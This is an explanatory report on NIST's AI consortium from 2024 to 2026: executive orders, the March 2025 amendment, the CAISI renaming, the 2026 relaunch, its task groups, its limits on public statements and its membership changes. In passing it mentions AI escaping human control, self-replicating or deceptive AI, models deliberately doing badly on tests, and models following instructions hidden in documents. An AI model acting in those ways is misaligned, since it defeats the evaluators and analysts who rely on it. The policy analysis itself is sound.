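| TRAINS | Federal agencies only | Agencies can join CAISI's evaluations | Some testing is classified | Findings go to national-security agencies |

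The consortium clearly mattered less to the large developers than their direct dealings with the government. They could talk privately with the government's testers about their own models, and they controlled access to those models, which the testers badly needed. METR and SecureBio also had their own agreements. CAISI kept evaluating models in 2025 while the consortium was quiet, which also suggests that the consortium was the less important channel.

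However, the direct agreements could not serve all of the consortium's purposes. A hospital can't learn how to manage the AI it has bought from tests of a new model's hacking ability, and five developers are poor judges of what would help a hospital. NIST needed to hear from a much wider group if it wanted people to use its general guidance.

Many members also had little chance of a direct agreement. In its briefing, NIST named only two of the nine catastrophic-risk organizations on the February 2024 list, METR and SecureBio, as separate partners, though it indicated that there were others. It named none of the ten rights and labor groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for instance, had no unreleased model to offer and no expertise in weapons, but in the consortium it could at least put its concerns to NIST's staff for a small fee.

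These groups could also comment on NIST's public drafts. Even METR, which had better connections than most, commented on the Generative AI Profile and the misuse draft. Consortium members had an advantage over public commenters because they could suggest ideas before NIST had written anything, when a document's scope is much easier to change. They lost that advantage when the working groups went quiet in 2025. METR still had its arrangements with developers, but members with no other connection again had to wait for the next public draft.

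## 2025: a rewritten agreement and a pause in the work

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST had set up the consortium to help carry out that order, but Biden had not written the consortium into it, so the members' agreements stayed in force. The AI Safety Institute also survived, although MeriTalk, which covers government technology, had warned two months earlier that it "could be in jeopardy" if Trump dropped the order.

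The repeal still removed much of the reason for the members' work. Developers no longer had to report red-team results to the government, so NIST's guidance on testing lost the indirect force that Biden had given it. The order's deadlines also ended, so NIST's staff had less reason to ask members for help quickly.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to maintain dominance in AI in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He told officials to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also wanted AI systems to be free of ideological bias, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. Most of the tasks in the consortium's agreement came from Biden's order, so the agreement was an obvious candidate for revision.

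### Departures and cuts at the institute

Elizabeth Kelly left her post as the institute's director in early February. Governments met in Paris that month for a summit on AI, but the institute's staff were not invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would no longer work on bias or disinformation, Fortune reported.

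The administration then included the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that the term covers newly hired civil servants, people who have moved between agencies and some new managers, all of whom are much easier to fire than other federal staff. On Trump's first day in office, the government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider dismissing them.

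Most of the institute's employees were probationary because the institute was new, so a government-wide rule threatened it far more than it threatened NIST's older laboratories. The firings are therefore weak evidence that anyone had singled out AI safety. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI experts at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's view of AI safety.

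The consortium depended on these people. It had no staff of its own, and under the agreement a NIST official made the final decisions, so members could not have drawn up a research plan and carried on without the agency. NIST's senior staff were changing too. In June the agency's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, introduced seven people in new leadership posts, six of them in an acting capacity, including the chief counsel and the head of standards coordination (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

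### The amendment of March 2025

In early March NIST sent the members a revised research agreement. Will Knight's WIRED article of 14 March is still the main public account of what changed.

| Subject | Before | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise NIST wanted from members | Included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | All three terms removed |
| Bias | Encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth | Asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" |
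| AI-made content | Included tools for authenticating content, tracing its origin and labeling it | These tools removed |
| America's position | Not among the nine tasks in the founding notice | One working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" |

The three deleted terms were among the 17 fields of expertise in NIST's founding notice of 2023. By deleting them, NIST expelled no one but signaled to members such as the National Fair Housing Alliance that it no longer wanted the main expertise they had come to offer. The change to the work on AI-made content was just as drastic, because authenticating and labeling such content had been most of the synthetic content group's job. Without those tasks, the group had little left to do except detection.

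According to Knight, the purpose of reducing ideological bias was "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The wording evidently came from Executive Order 14179, where the same two aims appear together. The phrase is odd in a research agreement with a measurement agency, since nobody has a test for whether an AI model enables human flourishing.

Ideological bias is easier to defend as a research subject. A tester can ask a model to assess two politicians with identical records but different parties, and see whether the answers differ. Testers use a similar method to detect discrimination, submitting two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. NIST could have asked members to study both, using the same statistical methods and many of the same people. By adding ideological bias and dropping discrimination, it made a political choice about which unfairness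 mattered.

### What happened to the catastrophic-risk tasks

Knight reported no deletions concerning red-teaming, or concerning weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous replication, the dangers NIST had named in the capability evaluation group's task in 2023. A group such as SecureBio or METR could therefore have concluded that its own work was mostly intact, even though the amendment had removed "AI safety" from the list of skills.

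The order's repeal may have harmed these groups more than the amendment did. The tasks of the red-teaming group and the safety and security group relied on the definition of dual-use foundation models in Biden's order, which included the danger of AI escaping human control. After Trump rescinded the order, NIST could still use the term, but it no longer had a president's instruction to take that danger seriously.

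The new instruction to improve America's position could also have affected testing. Knight did not say which working group received it, but the capability evaluations and red-teaming groups are the most likely because their job was to develop tests. Good tests can help a country's companies, for example by showing foreign customers that a product is secure. But a group with this instruction might hesitate to recommend a test that would embarrass the leading American companies because their models would fail it. There is no evidence that this happened, perhaps because the groups seem to have done so little afterwards.

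### Objections and reasons

Knight quoted a researcher at an organization working with the institute, who wanted to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. The researcher thought the deletions needed no explanation, and expected ordinary people to suffer because algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics might go unchecked. A second researcher, who had worked with the institute, called the new wording "wild" and asked what it even meant for humans to flourish.

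The first objection is right about what NIST now valued, but it probably overstates the effect on the public. NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, and the consortium had published nothing on discrimination under its own name. A bank that wanted to check its lending software for bias could still use the AI Risk Management Framework, and the new contract did not change anti-discrimination law. The public did lose research that might have improved those checks.

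Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, a consortium member, was more resigned. She told Knight that the changes came more or less straight from the White House, and that she was not surprised the plan had to change for the work to survive. The wording borrowed from Trump's order supports her first point. Her second is a reasonable defense of NIST's staff, who may have accepted the new wording so that they could keep their tests.

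Members had little choice, since NIST could end the membership of any organization that did not sign. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach both government scientists and their outside partners. She noted that political tensions were not new at NIST, despite its apolitical reputation.

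The administration explained its reasons most fully in July, four months after the amendment, when Trump signed an order on AI that the government buys. Michigan Public (2025) reported him saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and that the government would deal only with AI that pursued truth and "strict impartiality". The order described diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as forms of partisan bias and a threat to reliable AI.

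The concern behind this is fair, since millions of people get information from a few companies' chatbots and a consistent political slant in either direction would matter. But the order's examples all come from one side of American politics, which is hard to reconcile with strict impartiality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* compared the policy to the top-down censorship that Trump had accused technology companies of.

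### The records request from Alliance Defending Freedom

Some conservatives were also suspicious of the consortium. On 7 March 2025, around the time members received the amendment, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST for messages between the institute's staff and anyone working for a consortium member. It asked for messages that contained "misinformation", "disinformation", "malinformation", "harmful bias" or words beginning with "homogeniz", or mentioned bias in the same paragraph as AI. It also requested all other institute documents with the same terms.

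The search terms suggest that the group's lawyers had read NIST's Generative AI Profile. The terms included "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", one of the profile's 12 risks, and "GAI", its abbreviation for generative AI. The lawyers asked for nothing on weapons, hacking or loss of control. Their request covered only January 2023 to 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so it would not have covered the amendment or anything else NIST did under the new administration.

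In the request, Alliance Defending Freedom described the subject as "the government's regulation of private AI models" and cited a House subcommittee report titled *Censorship's Next Frontier*. On this view, the consortium was a place where officials and outside organizations could agree on what AI models should be allowed to say. NIST had no power to regulate models, and the surviving accounts of the working groups describe tests, templates and safeguards. But the members' work was confidential until NIST published it, so the agency could not easily have disproved the suspicion.

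Critics of Paul Christiano's appointment had wanted NIST to concentrate on harms such as bias and misinformation, but Alliance Defending Freedom objected to that work. The catastrophic-risk organizations took little part in this dispute, which may help explain why their subjects fared better than fairness in the March amendment.

The messages would be valuable to anyone studying the consortium. At least on bias and misinformation, they could show details that the agendas and minutes Todd Feathers had requested might not, such as who asked for a change and how NIST responded.

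### The institute becomes CAISI

In early June Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Burkhardt told NIST's advisory committee on 10 June that the center would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. He did not mention the consortium or a comparable role for universities and civil society.

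The center's new tasks included protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring that the United States dominated international AI standards, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*. The article argues that this put the future of the international network of AI safety institutes in doubt, but concedes that the old institute had also been a way for the United States to assert itself.

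Lutnick said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to techyes. He did not name loss of human control, and his focus on "demonstrable" risks was close to the rule NIST had used a year earlier, under Biden, to exclude that danger from the Generative AI Profile. The new mission was fairly similar to the old one for organizations that worked on biological weapons, but neither administration's approach was much help to those that studied deceptive or self-replicating AI.

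### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contained more than 90 recommended policies, over 25 of which named NIST, according to the agency's March 2026 briefing. One was for NIST to convene the "NIST AI Consortium", a name the agency did not adopt until May 2026.

The recommendation closely follows the 2023 founding notice, repeating its plan for a new measurement science and its search for "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The notice said these would help people develop AI and use it safely, but the plan says only that they would promote "the development of AI". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as part of the administration's general move away from safety.

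In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. This extended the March amendment's approach from an agreement that applied only to consortium members to a public document that many organizations use. The White House was more favorable to capability evaluation, asking NIST to support the science of evaluating AI models, continue national-security tests, and hold meetings at least twice a year where evaluators could share what they had learned.

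NIST renamed the consortium ten months later and wrote that the plan had "mandated" the consortium's work. The White House had used weaker wording, though an agency has good reason to treat a president's recommendations as orders. The instruction probably saved the consortium. Before July 2025, NIST could have let it lapse without anyone in the administration objecting.

### How far the work stopped

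NIST never announced a pause. The evidence for one comes mainly from what the agency said before and afterwards:

- **December 2024:** After the members' first meeting in person, NIST wrote that it expected to open applications to new members in 2025. The sentence was still there after an update to the page in February.
- **5 June 2025:** NIST updated its FAQ, which said that the agency was "not presently open to new letters of interest".
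- **27 March 2026:** In its briefing, NIST counted more than 290 organizations under the consortium's agreement, but listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its plans for the future.
- **29 May 2026:** NIST reopened applications and said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security.
- **July 2026:** In a new FAQ, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

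Membership therefore stayed closed throughout 2025. The chemical and biological group must have stopped at some point, because NIST restarted it. The new administration said this was one of the subjects it cared about, so the group probably didn't stop because of hostility to the topic.

For the five main working groups, the best evidence is the phrase "resume in earnest", which implies a long interruption but doesn't rule out an occasional call or a few messages. But in the Federal Register notice of May 2026, NIST described the consortium's research as "ongoing". That may have been legally true, because the agreements ran until January 2029, and perhaps a few people were still working on something. If NIST meant that the groups were meeting normally, the description is hard to reconcile with the FAQ.

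FedScoop called the renaming the first news of the consortium "in some time" and noted that NIST had not made records of its meetings or accomplishments public. The lack of records is weak evidence about 2025, since NIST had disclosed little more in 2024, when the groups were active. But in 2024 members gave interviews and announced that they had joined, and NIST published an account of the December meeting. Nothing similar is known from 2025, and there is no known evidence that any group kept meeting.

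The pause probably began after the March amendment. NIST would have had little reason to give a working group new instructions if it had already decided to stop the work. Staff cuts, changes of leadership and the wait for the Action Plan could all have contributed, as could that autumn's government shutdown, though it lasted only about six weeks. None of these explains why ten more months passed after the White House had asked NIST to convene the consortium. The agency may have had more urgent work, with over 20 other recommendations to carry out.

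Meanwhile, NIST consulted outsiders in other ways. In its March 2026 briefing, the agency reported about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents and more than 1,700 registrations for one webinar on standards. It had also published outlines of two preliminary standards for comment and was preparing roundtables on AI in health care, finance and education. CAISI kept testing models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities while the consortium's working group on that subject was inactive.

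These activities reached more people than the consortium did, and most were open to anyone. They were a poor substitute for the several months of work with NIST's scientists that some members had wanted.

### Why the change was easy

No law required NIST to have a consortium. The agency had created it with a notice in the Federal Register and a standard contract, so the next administration could rewrite its purpose or leave it idle without asking Congress. Members of both parties had tried to change this with two bills in 2024.

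Senators Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Todd Young (Republican) introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* in April 2024. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Ted Lieu (Democrat) introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* that September. Each bill would have written into law a NIST center for AI and a consortium to support it.

| | Senate bill | House bill |
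|---|---|---|
| Name of the NIST unit | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for setting up the consortium | 180 days | None |
| NIST's duty to consult members | At least every quarter | No fixed schedule |
| Members' role | Support the institute's work | Support the center, assess what stakeholders need and recommend ways to fill gaps |
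| Reports to Congress on members' contributions | Every year | Once, within two years |
| Expiry | None for the consortium | After six years |

The Senate bill would have made the 2025 pause much harder. NIST would have broken the law by going three months without consulting the consortium, and it would have had to report the members' contributions to Congress each year. It could not have removed "safety" from either body's name without new legislation. Under the House bill, NIST could have left the consortium inactive for long periods, but members would have had an explicit right to point out what the center was neglecting.

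The House bill would also have required NIST to give consortium members a confidential way to report violations of its scientific integrity policies. A researcher who objected to the March amendment could have used it instead of going to a journalist, though it is far from certain that new research priorities would have counted as a violation.

In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate bill's annual reports and the House bill's description of the consortium's purpose, but thought both bills relied too much on voluntary cooperation. Either bill would have made the consortium more secure, but neither would have given members a vote or required a balance between companies and other organizations, so the catastrophic-risk groups would not have gained a larger share of it.

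Industry and safety groups lobbied for the legislation together. On 21 October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the AI policy advocacy group ARI sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (ITI and ARI, 2024). They asked Congress to act by the end of the year to give the institute a legal basis and money for research and pre-release testing. They mentioned NIST's "close partnership with a cross-section of stakeholders" only in passing, which suggests that the consortium was not their main concern.

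The House Science Committee approved its bill two days after Obernolte introduced it (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee had voted for the other bill on 31 July (LegiScan, 2024), but Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December, the last action listed by GovInfo (2024). That left about two weeks, over Christmas, before the congressional session ended and both bills expired.

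Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in 2026, and the new version would authorize CAISI instead of a safety institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. It also provides for a consortium, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

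## The relaunch of 2026 and who was still a member

On 29 May 2026 NIST gave the consortium the name the White House had used in its Action Plan, and invited new members for the first time since January 2024. NIST (2026) announced in the Federal Register that it was "revising the scope of the Consortium's research". Members would now concentrate on measuring AI, encouraging innovation and helping people adopt the technology. NIST also wanted existing members to sign an amendment that limited what they could say in public.

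### The new scope

In 2026 NIST changed the consortium's purpose, mostly by shortening a sentence from the founding notice. In that notice, NIST (2023) wanted measurement techniques that would promote "safe and trustworthy AI, particularly for the most advanced AI systems". In 2026 it wanted much the same techniques to promote "the development and use of AI".

Dropping "safe" was the more obvious change, but dropping "the most advanced AI systems" may matter as much to groups such as METR, which work almost entirely on the most capable models. A consortium for AI in general could fulfil its purpose without studying those models, for example by working on crop forecasts and billing software.

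NIST gave three examples of the new work: building an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investing in science that uses AI, and promoting AI developed in the United States. The last is a trade policy, which is odd for a consortium with British, French and Canadian members. Adoption is easier to reconcile with safety. A hospital has good reason not to buy a diagnostic tool if it can't tell whether the tool works, so a reliable test could help both patients and the company selling it.

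The notice also contained a longer list of focus areas. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), these include chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, high-security data centers, health care, energy, agriculture and forensic science. Surprisingly, the list also includes the authentication of digital content, which NIST had removed from the members' work in March 2025, and monitoring after release, which had never had its own working group. Neither has a task group now, so it is unclear how much work NIST planned on them.

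NIST also allowed for national security research, and members might get closer to that work than they could under the 2023 agreement. According to PolicyRisk, NIST would choose the participants at its sole discretion and set the rules for classified work after the launch. METR might be able to use more of its experience in this research, but a defense contractor whose employees already have security clearances would find it easier to take part.

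### The six task groups

NIST replaced the five working groups of 2024 with six task groups. The last column of the table is a rough comparison, since NIST did not present the new groups as successors to the old ones.

| Task group | Planned work | Closest working group of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) zero draft | Draft a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Capability evaluations, loosely |
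| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Develop tools for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Risk management for generative AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Find and rank the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Capability evaluations |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Study misinformation, leaks, bad reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models | Red-teaming |
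| Documentation cards | Write templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests | Risk management for generative AI |
| Chemical and biological security | Share new ways of measuring and evaluating AI in these fields | Capability evaluations |

The TEVV group covers a different kind of testing from the earlier capability evaluations group. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that summarizes patients' records. A TEVV standard could help the hospital check that the summaries are accurate enough for doctors to use. A capability evaluation would test whether the model behind the assistant could also help someone grow a dangerous virus, which nobody designed it to do and the hospital would have no reason to test.

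Unlike ordinary NIST guidance, a finished zero draft goes to private standards bodies, which can change it. A small group that persuades NIST to include a particular test may have to defend it again to those bodies.

The annotation group could address a problem from the unpublished red-teaming exercise of October 2024, in which researchers found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to apply. Annotation usually means labeling examples by agreed rules, such as marking which of a model's answers are harmful. If two people label the same answer differently, a tester can learn very little from a count of harmful answers.

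The documentation cards seem to continue members' 2024 work on a reporting template. A card might state what a model is for, what data went into it, how it was tested and where it fails. Catastrophic-risk organizations could ask for a section on dangerous capabilities, though NIST's short description of the group does not indicate whether the group wants one.

BENGAL is a project with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It is meant to let analysts use language models with confidence. They need to know whether a model invents facts, reveals secrets or follows instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document, and red-teaming is a good way to find out. The project's description includes the word "misinformation", which the White House had told NIST ten months earlier to remove from its risk framework. The word was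 probably kept because here it refers to a model misleading an intelligence agency, which is much less controversial in Washington than claims on social media.

METR and Apollo Research probably have the most to gain from the group on evaluation methods, because its subject is so broad. They could argue, for example, that testers need a way to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The group would produce a set of priorities, though, and someone else might have to develop the tests.

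### Which catastrophic risks have a group

Chemical and biological security is the only area of catastrophic risk with its own task group. NIST wants this group to "share insights" on measurement and evaluation, a more modest assignment than that of the 2024 capability evaluations group, which was supposed to write guidance and benchmarks.

The group also has to work without SecureBio, which is no longer on the consortium's membership list, but other members have useful knowledge. RAND and Johns Hopkins University study biological threats, and Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, has to consider what its customers might do with an order.

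Several dangers from the 2024 research plan have no group by name:

- **Cyberattacks:** Cybersecurity is one of the focus areas, but BENGAL is about attacks on AI models, not attacks that AI could help someone carry out.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons:** Much of the relevant information is secret, and the government's TRAINS taskforce already covers nuclear security.
- **Autonomous replication:** None of the six descriptions mentions this danger.
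- **Loss of human control:** The new descriptions do not mention this either, and they no longer use the term "dual-use foundation model", which had covered it indirectly.

This selection largely fits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 promise to focus on "demonstrable" risks, although cybersecurity, one of his three examples, has no group. Members can still raise other subjects, and NIST expects the work to broaden as they build on it. But a researcher who wants to discuss self-replicating AI will first have to persuade a group that the subject belongs there, which wasn't necessary in 2024.

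### What members may say in public

NIST was inconsistent about whether existing members had to sign the amendment. In the Federal Register it wrote that they "may be asked" to sign, but in its announcement the same day it wrote that they "must sign". By late July it had sent draft amendments to every original member whose agreement was still active.

The amendment contains a three-sentence statement, which is all a member may say publicly about the consortium. In the first sentence, the member states that it is working with NIST on a measurement science to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The second is a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product or service. The third refers readers to the two Federal Register notices.

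In its July questions and answers, NIST told members that "any further public statements should not be made." It promised "appropriate action" against members that went further, without explaining what that would be. Expulsion is the obvious possibility. Members may repost news about the consortium on social media only if it came from NIST. An organization that plans an opinion article or similar piece should send the draft to NIST, whose staff will arrange for it to be reviewed and cleared.

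The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a company that sells AI audits could use its membership to suggest to customers that NIST approves of its product. NIST had supplied standard wording before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins the NIST Artificial Intelligence Safety Consortium* begins with what looks like the approved text of 2024, then adds that the organization is "honored" to be on the list and describes its record. The new rule forbids such additions, though they are harmless.

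It also restricts more useful statements. Much of what outsiders know about the consortium's first year comes from members' own comments, such as Apollo Research's post about its plans and Mica Endsley's interview, and members would now need NIST's permission to make such comments.

The amendment goes further than the 2023 confidentiality rule because it covers opinions as well as information. A member that says the consortium is too slow or has too many companies in it goes beyond the three sentences, even if it reveals nothing from a meeting. NIST could have prevented false claims of endorsement by banning only those claims.

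This matters little to most companies, which can do business without discussing the consortium, but it matters more to organizations that also campaign. The Future of Life Institute, now a member, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The approved statement doesn't prevent it from publishing another, but it would need clearance to cite its own experience as evidence that voluntary cooperation with NIST was failing.

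The rule could also make it awkward for members to lobby on the consortium itself. Congress is again considering a bill to write the consortium into law. Members know the most about whether regular meetings or reports would help, but the rule makes it risky for them to comment publicly. NIST did not address private conversations with lawmakers or testimony to Congress in its questions and answers, so a cautious member would have to ask.

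The answer on opinion articles is also badly worded. NIST refers only to "an external piece", which could include anything a member writes about AI. It presumably meant pieces about the consortium, because the rest of the section is about those and a university with hundreds of researchers could hardly send NIST every article they write.

NIST also tightened the rules for participation. An organization's agreement must name everyone who contributes, including people who help only temporarily or never deal with NIST. New people can't contribute until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them, and NIST will process amendments only after the current round. A researcher in a small group therefore can't ask an unlisted colleague to check some figures. NIST nevertheless promises on the renamed consortium's home page that its work will be "open and transparent".

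### The change to "super intelligence"

By October 2026 NIST had changed the consortium's vocabulary again. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump signed an executive order on 29 September that told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI but did not change the legal definition. The next day NIST updated its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

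The consortium's application page had also changed by 20 October. NIST had once invited organizations to help develop a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". On the page, it now invites them to help develop one "for super intelligence" and asks for expertise in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology".

Researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, which many of them consider the greatest danger. NIST is using the term for all AI, including a bank's customer service chatbot. The page is therefore not evidence that the consortium has taken up these researchers' concern, though a reader who doesn't know about the order could easily think so.

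The page's list of expertise changed more substantially. NIST asked for 17 kinds of expertise in 2023 and 11 in 2026. It dropped AI safety, fairness and red-teaming, among other kinds, and added security vulnerabilities. A red-teamer, who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, could still apply under security or testing, but a fairness specialist has no obvious heading. The list still includes interpretability, on which Apollo had asked the government for more research.

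### The membership list of October 2026

The list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries. Duquesne University, the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo each appear twice. NIST seems to have mistakenly combined two members in the entry "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", since the health insurer and the accounting firm were separate members in 2024. With these corrections, the list contains 188 organizations.

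The table uses the same categories as the count for February 2024. "Still listed" means an organization was on both lists, and "added" means it was only on the later one.

| Group | Feb. 2024 | Share | Still listed | Added | Oct. 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 18 | 8% | 12 | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| Other companies | 100 | 45% | 52 | 32 | 84 | 45% |
| Trade associations | 14 | 6% | 13 | 1 | 14 | 7% |
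| Universities | 35 | 16% | 27 | 13 | 40 | 21% |
| Catastrophic-risk organizations | 9 | 4% | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5% |
| Rights and labor groups | 10 | 5% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3% |
| Think tanks | 8 | 4% | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4% |
| Government | 3 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1% |
| Other nonprofits | 25 | 11% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6% |
| Total | 222 | 100% | 133 | 55 | 188 | 100% |

Industry, broadly defined, has 111 members, or 59 percent of the total, the same share as in 2024. This is surprising because 40 percent of the original members are missing and the consortium's new purpose is more commercial. Universities' share grew the most, while the share of rights groups and other nonprofits fell.

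Eight of the nine catastrophic-risk organizations are still members: Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, Gladstone AI, METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI. Only SecureBio is missing. The Future of Life Institute and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, have joined. AI developers outnumbered catastrophic-risk organizations two to one in 2024, but there are now 13 developers and 10 catastrophic-risk organizations. Catastrophic-risk organizations also outnumber banks, card networks and investment firms, which fell from ten to five.

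The Future Society, another nonprofit that was not on the first list, counts here as a think tank because it works on AI governance in general. Some people would group it with the catastrophic-risk organizations, which would bring that group to 11.

The wide count of 2024 also included RAND, Georgetown's CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Federation of American Scientists and the Frontier Model Forum, all of which are still members. The 2026 wide count adds these five as well as The Future Society and two companies that test the security of AI models, Irregular and Gray Swan. The total is 18 members, or just under 10 percent, compared with 17, or 8 percent, in 2024.

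Six developers are no longer on the list: the Allen Institute for AI, Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Imbue and Stability AI. This matters for guidance on open models because all but Imbue are known mainly or partly for releasing models that anyone can download. Meta and NVIDIA also release such models and are still members, but most of the smaller laboratories that do so have left the list. The only developer added is xAI, listed under its new name, SpaceXAI.

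Defense companies are more prominent than before. Boeing, General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin and RTX have joined Northrop Grumman and Palantir, which were members from the start. They would be natural candidates for any separate groups on national security.

Some of the 55 additions, such as the University of Illinois group that Newswise described, joined in early 2024, long before the relaunch but just too late for the first list. The Future of Life Institute may have joined at any time since then.

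### Why so many names are missing

The comparison with February 2024 understates the loss, because the consortium kept growing that year. NIST counted more than 290 members in March 2026, so the October list is over 100 names shorter, a drop of more than a third.

The new amendment is the most likely reason. NIST appears to have rebuilt the list from contracts, since many members are now listed under legal names that few people would recognize. Thomson Reuters, for example, is listed as West Publishing Corporation, and Indiana University as its trustees. If NIST includes only organizations that have signed the amendment, a missing name shows little more than that NIST had no signed copy by 20 October.

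NIST gives no reasons on the list, and different members probably had different ones:

- **Merger or closure:** Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024 and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. Both buyers are still members. Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits, shut down the same year.
- **Lapse:** NIST sent the amendment only to members with active agreements, which implies that some agreements had already ended.
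- **Delay:** A large organization's lawyers may still have been reading the contract. Accenture, Pfizer, Princeton, Stanford, Visa and Wells Fargo are all missing, and it would be strange if all six had left in protest.
- **Refusal:** Some members may have disliked the new purpose or the limits on public statements.

Refusal is most plausible for the rights groups. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Leadership Conference Education Fund and UnidosUS are all missing, as is Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on people. NIST had removed fairness from the consortium's work in 2025, and then asked organizations whose work is public advocacy to stop speaking about the consortium. Any of them could have decided that membership was no longer worthwhile.

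Chance alone could explain why so few of the ten rights groups remain. Sixty percent of all the original members are still listed, and if each rights group had the same chance of remaining, four or fewer would be left about one time in six. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had perhaps the best reason to leave, has stayed, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum are on the list for the first time.

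Concluding much from SecureBio's absence is similarly risky. SecureBio probably had less to gain from the consortium than most members did because it had a separate agreement with CAISI, but METR also had one and has remained a member.

### Activity since August 2026

None of the six task groups is publicly known to have met since August 2026, when NIST expected the work to resume, or to have produced a document. NIST did update the membership list and the application page in October, so someone is still administering the consortium.

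The silence is weaker evidence of inactivity than it was in 2025, because members who sign the amendment are no longer allowed to describe their work. NIST also plans to give the complete list of projects, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the consortium was active until NIST published something, probably a zero draft or a set of documentation cards.

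NIST is still recruiting members and plans to review new letters about twice a year. It created the application page in December 2025, five months before the relaunch. The government's approval for the application form runs until 30 September 2029, eight months after the original agreements expire.
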